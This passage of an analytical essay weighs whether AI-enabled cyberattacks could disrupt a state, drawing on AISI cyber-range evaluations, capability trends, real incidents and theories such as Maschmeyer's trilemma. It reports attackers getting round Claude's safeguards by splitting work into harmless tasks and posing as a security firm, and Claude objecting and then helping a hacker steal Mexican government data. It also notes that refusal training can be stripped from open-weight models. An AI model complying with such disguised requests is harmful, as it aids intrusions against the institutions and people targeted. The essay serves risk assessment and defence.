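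AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking, so the results measure what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November with tighter restrictions on riskier requests, and offers a more permissive version only to security professionals it has approved. Such safeguards help, but in February 2026 AISI published an automated method for getting past the defences of even the best-protected AI systems.

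The model succeeded in all twelve runs on Zero Energy, which would be unlikely if its true success rate there were below roughly 78%. But because all twelve runs were on the same network, they are much weaker evidence of its reliability on other networks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, covered a wider range of targets. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities and might pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that it did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". AISI also calls Zero Energy hardened, so the word evidently covers different levels of protection.

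GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at getting into a network. It solved Zero Energy every time it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. But it was hardly any better at avoiding detection, scoring 52% on Irregular's evasion tests compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra did not have to hide from anyone on Zero Energy, so its improvement might have been smaller on a range with active defenders.

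OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its safety framework. A model can qualify for that rating either by finding and exploiting zero-days in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy supports the rating under the second condition. The first condition is closer to what would threaten a state, but a simulated research company can provide only indirect evidence about it.

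None of these three ranges had both strong defences and industrial equipment. The models have beaten a simulated industrial system with weak defences and a better-protected office network with no industrial equipment. An attacker targeting a power grid might have to overcome strong defences and take control of industrial equipment in the same operation, and would then still have to turn control of the computers into lasting disruption.

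### How fast the ability is growing

AISI also measures progress with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. It uses the time a human expert would need as the measure of length. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability, so AISI would expect it to succeed four times out of five on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. If the horizon doubles every d months, then after t months it has grown from H₀ to:

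H = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. At the revised rate the horizon grows about sixfold in a year, compared with about threefold at the earlier rate.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend. The faster trend, starting from Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon in September 2025, would have put the horizon at less than an hour by spring 2026. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six of AISI's tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. AISI could no longer measure the model's horizon properly because the test suite had no task longer than 12 hours.

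Other groups have found similar rates. Results from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, imply a doubling every 4.2 months for software engineering. Lyptus Research, which tested models alongside ten security professionals, found a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

These estimates are based on fairly little data. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest, and few people had attempted the longest ones. It also limited the models to 2.5 million tokens per task, far fewer than on its ranges, because without the limit they succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. The pre-Mythos estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, though. It is therefore much more certain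 that the horizon is growing than how fast, and AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction.

### Who gets the capability, and when

OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models on their own computers, so they can refuse a request, watch for misuse, ban a customer or withdraw a model. They lose most of that control once someone publishes an equally good open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, run and modify. Users can remove its training to refuse harmful requests and run it where no company can monitor it, and the developer cannot take it back. Until open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones, a few companies can therefore decide who has the capability, and defenders can use it first.

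In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released during most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, was the best open-weight model tested. It matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks, and got about as far on The Last Ones as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI gives more weight to the short tasks because it has many more of them.

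The safeguards in the open models barely hindered the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model, occasionally refused a task, so the testers tried again a few times. A 100-million-token run cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

If the same delay applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, anyone could download a model of similar skill between about March and June 2027. AISI cautions against this extrapolation. It measured the delay against models from before Mythos Preview, and open-weight developers may take longer to match the big improvements since then. In July, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, and found that it also trailed the leading American closed models.

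Attackers can still use closed models despite the delay. Some buy access from illegal resellers, and others trick the model into helping them, as the hackers in Anthropic's 2025 case did.

### What attackers have done with AI

Critics of the alarm over Mythos point out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests and that its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. Epoch AI, a research group, cites this argument in its review of the public evidence on Mythos Preview. The uneventful launch is weak evidence about what a determined government could do, because GPT-5.5 had safeguards and a government might wait for a war to attack. It is better evidence that skill at hacking does not quickly lead to large-scale harm, which is consistent with the real attacks so far.

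#### Anthropic's espionage case, 2025

The campaign that alarmed Senator Murphy is the best-known case. Anthropic detected it in September 2025 and disclosed it two months later. It estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work, including searching for vulnerabilities, breaking in and sorting the stolen data. People chose the targets and made a handful of important decisions in each operation. They got around Claude's safeguards by splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks and pretending to be a security company testing its clients' defences.

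The hackers succeeded against only a small number of the roughly 30 organisations. Claude also made mistakes that slowed them down, such as reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as secret. The known harm was stolen data, with no reported disruption of services. The 80% to 90% figure is Anthropic's own, and outside researchers complained that the company had not published the technical evidence needed to check its account.

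#### The Mexican government breach

A single unidentified hacker began attacking Mexican government bodies in December 2025, according to the Israeli security company Gambit Security. The hacker asked Claude in Spanish to find weaknesses in government networks, write programs to exploit them and work out how to automate data theft. Claude objected at first and later complied. Gambit said the hacker took about 150 gigabytes of data over roughly a month, including taxpayer and voter records. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no sign of a break-in.

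If Gambit is right, one person did what might previously have required a team, and did it to the kinds of institution a state needs to collect taxes and hold elections. But a government can still collect taxes after someone steals a copy of its tax register. A hacker with the same access would do more harm by deleting or altering the register, and the case does not show how well Mexico could have recovered from that.

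#### The rise in autumn 2026

Until the autumn, there was little sign of a general increase in cyberattacks. In September, the journalist Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

By November 24 the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers combined cheap open-weight models, or illegally resold access to closed ones, with software that lets AI agents carry out a series of attack steps. Security professionals had designed this software for authorised tests. The most prominent example was Artex, which attackers reportedly used in an incident at the European Commission. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper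 and more persistent. According to the NCSC, however, the attackers exploited only familiar weaknesses, and their software gave the typical attacker no new capability.

Japan saw a sharper increase. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, about eight times the rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the regulator's count does not separate AI-assisted attacks from others. On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported. Attacks on infrastructure are closer to an existential threat than the theft of personal data is, but attackers who target a power company do not necessarily get into its systems,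 let alone cut off its customers.

### The British forecast to 2028

The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* forecasts developments to 2028, using classified intelligence, academic research and information from industry. The NCSC's most relevant forecast for a state is in the title of a November 2026 announcement, *Cyber chief: UK facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years*. The centre blamed "tech on the cheap", its phrase for years of underinvestment that have left old weaknesses that AI can find.

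In its annual review that month, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judged AI unlikely to change the basic goals of hostile groups but "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their operations. In British intelligence assessments, "highly likely" conventionally means a probability of about 80% to 90%. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. He said this was because AI could find and exploit long-tolerated vulnerabilities on a much larger scale, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026).

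This forecast supports the first premise more than the whole argument. Attacks on infrastructure within two years could range from failed attempts to long blackouts. If hostile groups' goals stay the same, most criminals will still want money and most spies secrets, and neither usually gains from destroying the country they are stealing from.

### Faster and cheaper, or something new?

Writers at CSIS, which also published Faulhaber's blackout scenario, have objected that AI mainly makes familiar attacks faster and cheaper. Horne gave almost the same explanation in November. The summer's accidents also support this view, because when AI models reached real companies' systems during security tests, most of them got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

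The December results partly answer the objection. On Zero Energy, the Astra models devised new techniques against a network with no planted weakness, which is more than a faster version of a familiar attack. The NCSC titled its response *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, much stronger language than Horne had used four weeks earlier. But AISI saw these techniques in a simulation without defenders, from models with their safeguards off. The objection still describes well the attacks that the NCSC investigated in the autumn, many of which probably used weaker models than the Astras. A full answer would require a model to devise new techniques against active defenders, or a real attacker to break into a well-defended organisation in a new way.

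The first premise does not depend on the answer, however. It requires only that AI lets attackers into the systems a state depends on, and familiar attacks can do that. Chinese hackers kept access to American infrastructure for years before AI could do much to help them. Since the systems were already vulnerable, AI may mainly increase how many of them an attacker can enter at once. At 20 hours each, breaking into a thousand networks like The Last Ones would take one human expert about ten years of full-time work. A thousand runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on the harder Zero Energy would cost $168,000, and an attacker with enough computing power could do them all in the same week. Real networks would be less uniform and some would have alert defenders, so many of those attempts would fail. But a government planning to disrupt a whole country would need many break-ins at about the same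 time, and the shortage of skilled people used to make that difficult.

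## Whether a break-in can cause disruption that is both widespread and lasting

The second premise requires disruption that reaches much of a country and lasts a long time. An intruder in a power company's computers harms few people outside the company until the power goes off, and does little harm to the state if the power comes back the same evening. Jason Healey, the historian who rejected Mullen's nuclear comparison, found no such widespread and lasting disruption in the first 25 years of cyber conflict. The effects had been "either widespread but fleeting, or persistent but narrowly focused", according to the Atlantic Council's *The Lessons of Cyber Conflict History, So Far* (2013), an extract from a book he edited.

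Later attacks have partly departed from this pattern. Criminals have crippled a single nationwide service for months and halted production at one large manufacturer for long enough to measurably reduce Britain's GDP. But no cyberattack has yet deprived most of a country of several essential services for weeks.

### Healey's test

Healey thought that hackers could knock out many targets at once but would struggle to keep them down while the owners worked to restore them. He found no confirmed deaths from cyberattacks and little evidence of even a blip in any country's GDP. But in an op-ed for the Atlantic Council, he warned that the "true existential cyberdanger" would probably come after the United States connected its electrical grid to the internet, because attackers could then damage things made of concrete and steel.

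He did not say how many people or how many days would count. For a threat to a state, "widespread" should mean that a large share of the population loses an essential service, and "lasting" should mean at least several weeks. By this standard, the October 2023 attack on the British Library was lasting but not widespread. Some of the library's services are still unavailable three years later, which hampers historians but does not endanger the United Kingdom.

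| Attack | What stopped | For how long | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, 2007 | Websites of banks, newspapers and the government | Hours at a time, over about three weeks | No significant loss of GDP |
| Ukraine's grid, 2015 | Power to about 225,000 customers | One to six hours | No reliable figure |
| Ukraine's grid, 2016 | About a fifth of Kyiv's power | About an hour | No reliable figure |
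| NotPetya, 2017 | Computers at thousands of organisations, mostly in Ukraine | Days to months | About $10 billion worldwide |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | A pipeline carrying almost half of the US East Coast's fuel | Five days | $4.4 million ransom, plus lost business |
| Costa Rica, 2022 | Tax and customs systems, then health service computers | About two months | About $30 million a day, by business estimates |
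| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Car production | Five weeks | £1.9 billion |
| Polish energy sites, 2025 | Remote control of at least 30 wind and solar farms, and one plant's turbine | A short outage at the plant | No published figure |

None of these attacks caused a confirmed death.

### The cases that come closest

#### NotPetya

NotPetya was a program that Russian military intelligence released in Ukraine in June 2017. It spread by itself and permanently scrambled the data on each computer it reached. It hit Ukrainian ministries, banks, hospitals and power companies on the same day, then spread to multinational companies that did business in Ukraine.

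NotPetya forced the Danish shipping company Maersk to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, which took ten days. It might have taken far longer, but one copy of a directory that the whole network needed survived because a power cut in Ghana had disconnected it. Maersk's chairman later said that the volume of goods it moved fell by only 20%, because employees kept working by hand. The disruption from NotPetya was widespread, and lasting for some victims, but most of the essential services it affected came back within days.

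#### Colonial Pipeline

Hackers broke into Colonial Pipeline's office computers in May 2021, and the company shut down its pipeline as a precaution. The pumps and valves were undamaged, so the pipeline could restart within a week. Thousands of filling stations still ran dry, partly because drivers rushed to fill their tanks.

#### Costa Rica and Ireland

In April 2022 a ransomware gang attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry, which shut down its tax and customs systems for about two months. At the end of May another gang attacked the public health service, which had to reschedule tens of thousands of appointments. If losses had stayed at $30 million a day for the full two months, they would have totaled about 2.5% of Costa Rica's annual output. The true figure was probably much lower, because customs officers went back to paper forms and the economy still grew by more than 4% that year.

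In 2021, ransomware forced Ireland's health service to shut down all its computers, and it took about four months to restore them fully. Hospitals cancelled many appointments but kept treating emergencies.

These two cases are exceptions to Healey's pattern if disrupting one essential service is enough, but not if society as a whole must stop working, because lights, telephones and shops in both countries were unaffected. "Lasting" may also refer to either the computer outage or the loss of the service, which can differ in length because people can often provide a slower version of a service without the computers.

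#### Jaguar Land Rover

A cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover halted production for five weeks from September 1, 2025 and affected about 5,000 businesses. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that rates cyber incidents, put the cost at £1.9 billion and did not expect a full recovery until January 2026, according to *Jaguar Land Rover hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history* (2025). The government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to keep suppliers in business.

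That cost is about 0.06% of Britain's annual GDP. But it fell mostly within a few weeks, and official statisticians estimated that the drop in car production took almost 0.2 percentage points off GDP in September, so Healey's remark about blips is out of date. Wells (2025) reported that the centre rated the attack, the costliest cyberattack in British history, only a category 3 on its five-point scale, which allows for much worse attacks.

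#### Poland's energy sites

On December 29, 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers sabotaged at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national cyber response team, found that the attackers cut the farms' links to the grid operators but did not interrupt generation. Even if all 30 farms had stopped producing, the national grid would have stayed stable. On the same day, security software stopped the attackers from erasing data at a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers.

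Over six months later, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed an attack on another heating plant, which serves 50,000 residents. The attackers stopped a steam turbine there, but the operators reacted quickly and nobody lost their heating. Britain and the European Union blamed Russia's Federal Security Service, according to SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia’s FSB* (2026). A capable state was trying to destroy energy equipment in winter, so its failure is better evidence for Healey's pattern than the restraint of criminals who want a ransom.

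#### Deaths, and an unfinished case

There is now evidence that cyberattacks have killed people. In 2025 a London hospital trust said that a 2024 ransomware attack on its blood-testing provider had contributed to a patient's death by delaying a test result. Hannah Neprash and colleagues at the University of Minnesota estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 elderly patients from 2016 to 2021. These numbers are a tiny fraction of the deaths in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria.

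In a more recent case, Britain's welfare department took its online benefits and pensions services offline in late November 2026 because of a cyber incident, disrupting access for millions of people (Stevenson, 2026, *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge*). This case may yet test the pattern, because the department serves the whole country and it is not yet clear how long recovery will take.

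### Why physical damage is hard to spread

A program that crashes one Windows computer can usually crash a million others, because they are nearly identical. Power stations and waterworks differ much more from one another, because engineers build each one from several makers' equipment and modify it over decades. An attacker who has learned how to damage one site may therefore have to start again at the next. The builders of Stuxnet reportedly tested it on copies of the Iranian centrifuges it was meant to damage. Iran still rebuilt quickly, according to a sceptical essay from the Cato Institute.

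Safety devices are another obstacle. A protective relay, for example, monitors a power line and disconnects it if the current or voltage becomes dangerous. Many such devices work on their own, regardless of the commands the control room's computers send to other equipment. In 2017 attackers reached the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant but triggered it by mistake, and it shut the plant down as designed. The case is only partly reassuring, because the attackers had gained access to a system that was supposed to be out of their reach.

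People can also take over from the computers. In 2015 Ukrainian engineers drove to the affected substations and switched the power back on by hand. The companies then ran parts of their networks manually for months while they repaired their control systems, and customers had electricity throughout. After the 2016 attack, the security company Dragos concluded that the hackers had also tried to disable protective devices so that restoring the power might damage equipment, but that part of the attack failed.

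The political scientist Dunn Cavelty (2018) argued from cases like these, in *Why cyberattacks don't work as weapons*, that cyberattacks make poor weapons because it is hard to control their effects or to cause actual violence with them. She called fears of a "digital meltdown" unfounded. But the obstacles to attackers can shrink when utilities save money by standardising their equipment and running substations remotely, which leaves fewer people who know how to operate the substations by hand.

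Uniformity may explain much of Healey's pattern. Because office computers are alike, one flaw can affect millions of them, but the same repair works on all of them. Damage spreads slowly among industrial sites, which differ from one another, but each repair may need special parts. Disruption could be both widespread and lasting if many sites used the same physical equipment and that equipment took a long time to replace. The Polish follow-up report contains a hint of such uniformity. CERT Polska found that a configuration mistake that helped the attackers get into the smaller heating plant was common in Poland, and it believes the same set-up is widely used abroad.

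### What would make damage last

#### Destroyed equipment

Large transformers, which raise or lower the voltage on long-distance power lines, are probably the hardest part of a grid to replace. Manufacturers build many of them to order, and a replacement takes 18 months to three years, according to *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a paper hosted by Harvard.

The best evidence that a cyberattack can destroy heavy electrical equipment is a 2007 test at Idaho National Laboratory, in which researchers used remote commands to make a 27-ton diesel generator wreck itself. The test showed that this was possible, but it involved one machine and a setup prepared in advance. No publicly known cyberattack has destroyed a large transformer.

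An attacker may be able to cause a large blackout by disabling fewer sites than the size of a grid suggests. In 2014 the Wall Street Journal reported on an internal study by the US energy regulator, which found that losing nine important substations on a hot day could black out most of the country. Other officials disputed the study's assumptions. It also modelled physical attacks, and switching substations off would cause a much shorter blackout than destroying their transformers.

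#### Corrupted backups

A company with good backups can wipe its computers and restore its data, so ransomware gangs often look for the backups first. Bahrami and colleagues describe a slower method, in which an AI agent spends weeks making small changes to the backups. The owner would then restore data that was already wrong. For a bank or a land registry, this could be worse than losing a week's records, because nobody would know which entries to trust.

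An offline copy made before the break-in would defeat the method, though the owner would lose everything recorded since. The risk is therefore greatest when an intruder goes unnoticed for longer than the owner keeps old copies.

#### A grid that has to start from nothing

Most power stations need electricity to start, because their pumps, fans and control systems run on it. Restarting a grid after a total blackout is called a black start. Grid operators begin with a few stations that can start by themselves, such as hydroelectric dams. They use each one to power a small area and start the next station, adding customers gradually so that supply and demand stay balanced. Then they connect the areas to one another.

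Spain and Portugal restarted their grids after an accidental blackout on April 28, 2025, and most customers had power again by the next morning. They had undamaged equipment, working control rooms and help from France and Morocco. Restarting a grid would be much harder with intruders still in the control systems, especially after the batteries in substations and telephone masts ran out. The Texas grid came within minutes of complete collapse during a winter storm in February 2021, and its operator said afterwards that recovery could have taken weeks or even months.

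### Common-mode failure and cascades

Engineers protect important systems by adding a spare. If two power supplies are each down 1% of the time, independently, both are down at once 0.01% of the time. But if they share a component that is down 0.5% of the time, both are down at least 0.5% of the time, or at least 50 times as often. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when systems fail together because they share a component or flaw.

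The clearest recent example was an accident on July 19, 2024, when the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The crashes disrupted organisations that had little in common except their security software. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and some banks and emergency call centres lost their systems.

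CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the crashed computers one at a time. About 97% were working again within a week. The accident affected less than 1% of the world's Windows computers, which shows that a small share of machines can cause great disruption if important services depend on them. An attack through the same route could have been much worse, since the faulty update left people's data intact and CrowdStrike published repair instructions almost immediately.

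In a cascade, one system's failure causes others to fail in turn. Without electricity, water pumps stop, card payments fail and phone masts run down their batteries. Hospitals have generators, but these need diesel, and the pumps at the fuel depot may need electricity. Some of these dependencies form loops. During the 2021 Texas storm, power cuts stopped equipment that supplied natural gas, which deprived gas-fired power stations of fuel and made the power cuts worse. About half the state's population had to boil their tap water, and officials counted 246 deaths from the storm.

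Loops like this are the best reason to think that an attack could do more harm than the attackers planned. They also have limits. The cascade in Texas ended within days, as the weather warmed and operators rationed the remaining power, and the state government kept functioning.

Failures that occur close together do not necessarily share a cause. In November 2026 the United States had a daylong Microsoft outage, a nationwide halt to flights and problems at several banks, all within about a week. None of these disruptions lasted long. *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026) reports that officials found no evidence that the incidents shared a cause or were deliberate. President Trump blamed old equipment for the halted flights.

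### Maschmeyer's trilemma

Lennart Maschmeyer, a security researcher at ETH Zürich, offered a theory of why cyberattacks disappoint the people who launch them. Hackers depend on an adversary's own systems and have to stay hidden inside them, which takes effort and limits what they can do. Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), argued that this forces a trade-off among three things:

- Speed is the time from the start of an operation until it has an effect.
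- Intensity combines how badly the attack hurts each target with how many targets it hits.
- Control is the attacker's power over the target system and over what happens as a result.

An attacker who gains in speed, damage or control usually loses in the other two. NotPetya took about six months to develop and caused enormous damage, but the Russian unit that made it had little control over where it spread. The unit then spent twelve months on a successor, BadRabbit, which did not spread automatically and encrypted data reversibly. BadRabbit reached only about 200 targets and caused minor disruption. Even so, 65% of the victims were in Russia, so control was evidently still difficult.

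Maschmeyer studied five Russian operations against Ukraine and found the trade-off in all of them. None measurably advanced Russia's goals. In *Russia's Countervalue Cyber Approach*, Wilde reached a similar conclusion after looking at a decade of Russian attacks on Ukrainian civilian infrastructure. The wartime attacks seem to have united Ukrainians instead of demoralising them.

Five operations by one country against another are a narrow basis for a general law, and the study left out ransomware as unimportant to competition between states. This omission matters because ransomware caused the long disruptions in Ireland and Costa Rica. *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (Healey, 2022), a largely admiring response, raised this problem and also argued that the theory neglects attacks in which one operation reaches many victims. Russian spies got access to 18,000 organisations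 in this way by tampering with one company's software, SolarWinds. Healey added that many small attacks may have a cumulative effect that a study of individual operations would miss.

Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, replied that cyber operations tend to become less effective as the attacker's goal becomes more important and urgent. If so, the trade-off would be worst for an attacker trying to end a state. But an attacker with that goal could give up most of its control. A government trying to sabotage one weapons factory has to avoid the hospital next door, while one trying to paralyse a whole country may not care what else it hits, as long as the damage doesn't spread back home. Maschmeyer's original article likewise expected a state that was losing ground to accept more risk.

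#### What AI relaxes

GPT-6.2 Astra's 15-hour runs on Zero Energy showed that AI can speed up an attack. Some of the preparations for the attack in Poland may have taken far longer. CERT Polska found suspicious activity at the larger heating plant as early as March 2025, nine months before the attempt to erase its data, but could not confirm that the same group was responsible.

AI also increases the number of targets an attacker can handle. Intensity depends on both this number and the severity of the damage at each target, and there is less evidence that AI increases severity. An AI model can read equipment manuals much faster than a person can, and one model has completed an attack exercise on a simulated industrial system with weak defences. But a model still cannot easily determine how an old pumping station will react to an unusual command without trying it, and a failed attempt may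 reveal the attack.

AI's effect on control is the hardest to judge. Maschmeyer thought AI might improve control by mapping networks and coordinating large operations, but would also help defenders detect intruders. Healey doubted that most defenders could afford such tools. Attackers who use AI agents also face a new risk that the agents will do something unplanned, as they did in the summer's accidents during security tests.

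AI has therefore probably eased the trilemma without removing it. The biggest gains are in the speed and number of break-ins, which make disruption more widespread. How long the disruption lasts depends more on severity, and there is less evidence that AI has increased it.

### The case that AI-enabled attacks rival physical weapons

Bahrami and colleagues disagree with most of that assessment. Two of the five authors work at Dreadnode, a company that builds AI agents for hacking, and others are at Cisco and RAND. They accept that cyberattacks have so far been too slow, weak and unreliable to count as strategic weapons, but they blame the limits of human operators. An AI system, they argue, could monitor thousands of targets, detect when a software update had closed one way in, and find another. The attacker's weapon would be this ability to keep producing attacks, so exposing any one attack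 would matter little.

They argue that damage lasts when an attacker causes new faults faster than people can repair them, because the backlog grows and the system never returns to normal. If a grid were held in that state for weeks, they write, the people who depend on it could not tell it from one destroyed by bombs.

Even if attackers disable systems faster than crews can repair them, the disruption will not last unless the attackers can also get back into repaired systems or break equipment that crews cannot repair quickly. Suppose attackers can reach 100 substations and disable 20 a day, while crews repair 12 a day. If the attackers can disable repaired substations again, the number out of service grows by eight a day, and all 100 are out within two weeks. But if the crews disconnect each repaired substation from the computer network and run it by hand, the attackers run out of new targets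 after five days, and the crews finish on the ninth.

The paper's main real-world evidence is a series of operations against Iran that it attributes to Israel. One disabled about 80% of the country's 4,300 petrol stations in October 2021, and another disabled about 70% in December 2023. The second attack supports the idea that attackers can get back in. But Iran restored normal service about 12 days after the first attack, so the disruption was widespread but fairly brief. That attack also took place a year before the release of ChatGPT. The paper's inference that AI made Israel's later operations sustainable rests mainly on the amount of work involved, which is weaker support than direct evidence of what the AI did.

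The paper concedes that the public record contains no complete example of an AI-enabled strategic campaign, and its regional blackout is a thought experiment. Since the paper appeared in March 2026, AISI's tests have supported its claims about speed. Its claims about permanence still depend on attackers destroying transformers and backups, which no AI-enabled attack has yet done on a large scale.

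### How large the loss would be

The economic cost of a disruption depends on how much it stops and for how long. As a rough share of a year's output, the loss is:

L = s × d / 365

If a break-in stops 40% of a country's economic activity for 10 days, the country loses about 1.1% of its annual output. If the stoppage lasts 180 days, the loss is about 20%. Duration can therefore determine whether an attack causes a bad quarter or a depression, so evidence about how long attacks last matters at least as much as evidence about how many computers AI can break into.

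The formula assumes that activity stays at the same low level and then recovers all at once. If it recovered steadily over the 180 days, the loss would be about half as large, or 10%. The formula also doesn't account for work that people make up later, such as overtime at a car factory, so it overstates the loss from short disruptions.

For long disruptions, the formula probably understates the cost. A town can manage for a day without running water, but thirty days without it cause much more than thirty times the harm, because businesses go bankrupt, people leave, and unmaintained equipment breaks down. The formula also omits lives and trust in the government, which matter more than output to whether a state survives. Ukraine's economy shrank by almost 30% in 2022, but the state did not collapse.

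In 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge modeled a hypothetical attack that damaged 50 generators in the northeastern United States and left 93 million people without power. They estimated the loss at $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. These losses equal about 1.3% and 5.5% of a year's American output, though the model spread them over five years. By the formula, the country would lose the lower amount if 29% of its economy, roughly the share of its people who lost power, stopped for 17 days.

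In a 2023 Lloyd's scenario, an attack on a major payments system cost the world economy an average of $3.5 trillion over five years, and $16 trillion in the worst version. The $16 trillion loss is about 15% of one year's world output, but only about 3% of output over the five years.

Almost all these figures are far above the cost of any real cyberattack and below the 20% in the 180-day example. They do not rule out 20%, because insurers design scenarios around losses they might have to pay. Since 2023, Lloyd's has required its insurers' standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Insurers therefore largely do not cover the most extreme cases and have less reason to model them.

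## Whether defence and recovery can keep pace

The third premise is that defenders cannot protect and repair their systems as fast as attackers can damage them. In 2026 AI found software flaws far faster than people fixed them, which supports the premise. But the year's biggest scare, over flaws in software that runs about 70% of websites, led to no known wave of break-ins. A state can also survive many successful cyberattacks, as long as it restores essential services in time.

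### The offence–defence balance

The offence–defence balance describes how cheap and easy it is to attack compared with protecting and repairing. Political scientists developed the idea to study wars between armies, where trenches and machine guns favoured the defender. A single balance is too simple for computer security, because defence involves several jobs and AI does not help equally with all of them.

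| Job | Who gains more from AI so far | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Defenders, if they search first | Both sides can use similar models, but owners can search their code before releasing it |
| Fixing flaws | Attackers | People still have to check each flaw and make sure the repair works |
| Installing fixes | Attackers | A published fix reveals the flaw, while owners need time to test and install it |
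| Detecting intruders | Probably attackers | AI can read records of network activity quickly, but a mistaken response can stop a working system |
| Restoring service | Neither | Success depends mostly on equipment, staff and copies of data prepared in advance |

### One flaw against many steps

Security professionals often say that an attacker needs only one flaw, while defenders have to close them all. Suppose a government has n systems exposed to the internet, and each is free of usable flaws with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are safe is:

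P = qⁿ

If each of 1,000 systems independently has a 99.9% chance of withstanding an attack, the chance that all of them do is only about 37%, so an attacker who tries them all will probably get into at least one.

Attacking every possible target used to take too much skilled labour. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that this protected small and unusual targets, which were not worth an expert's time. A criminal using AI agents can fail against most targets and still make money. If each attempt cost $168, GPT-6.2 Astra's median for a solved run on Zero Energy, a criminal who expected a $50,000 ransom would profit if one attempt in 250 succeeded. But the paper models a criminal who doesn't care which victims pay. A government trying to black out a country needs particular power stations to fail at about the same time,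 so it would not succeed if it missed most of its targets.

A single flaw also gives an intruder only initial access. If defenders have a chance d of catching and stopping the intruder at each later step, the chance of completing k steps is (1 − d)ᵏ. With d at 5% and the 32 steps of The Last Ones, that is about 19%. After initial access, then, defenders need to succeed only once to stop the attack. But this requires someone to be monitoring the network, and many small networks have no one doing so.

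Defenders can also search their own code for flaws before attackers do. Zhuo and colleagues want them to build AI agents that attack copies of their systems in closed cyber ranges, to learn what an attacker would find. This works best if usable flaws are fairly scarce. If there are so many that attackers and defenders rarely find the same ones, fixing a thousand barely slows an attacker.

### Project Glasswing

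Anthropic started Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026 to give defenders this head start. Selected organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview to look for vulnerabilities before equally capable models became widely available. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, about 50 organisations had access at first, including twelve major technology partners, and the programme later added about 150 more in over 15 countries. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October Anthropic invited applications from infrastructure operators of any size, including regional hospitals and town utilities.

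The partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of all these vulnerabilities were rated high or critical severity. Fewer than half of the partners surveyed said how many they had fixed, so outsiders cannot calculate the overall repair rate.

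The open-source part is easier to follow, because Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals. These are the figures for November 2, 2026:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
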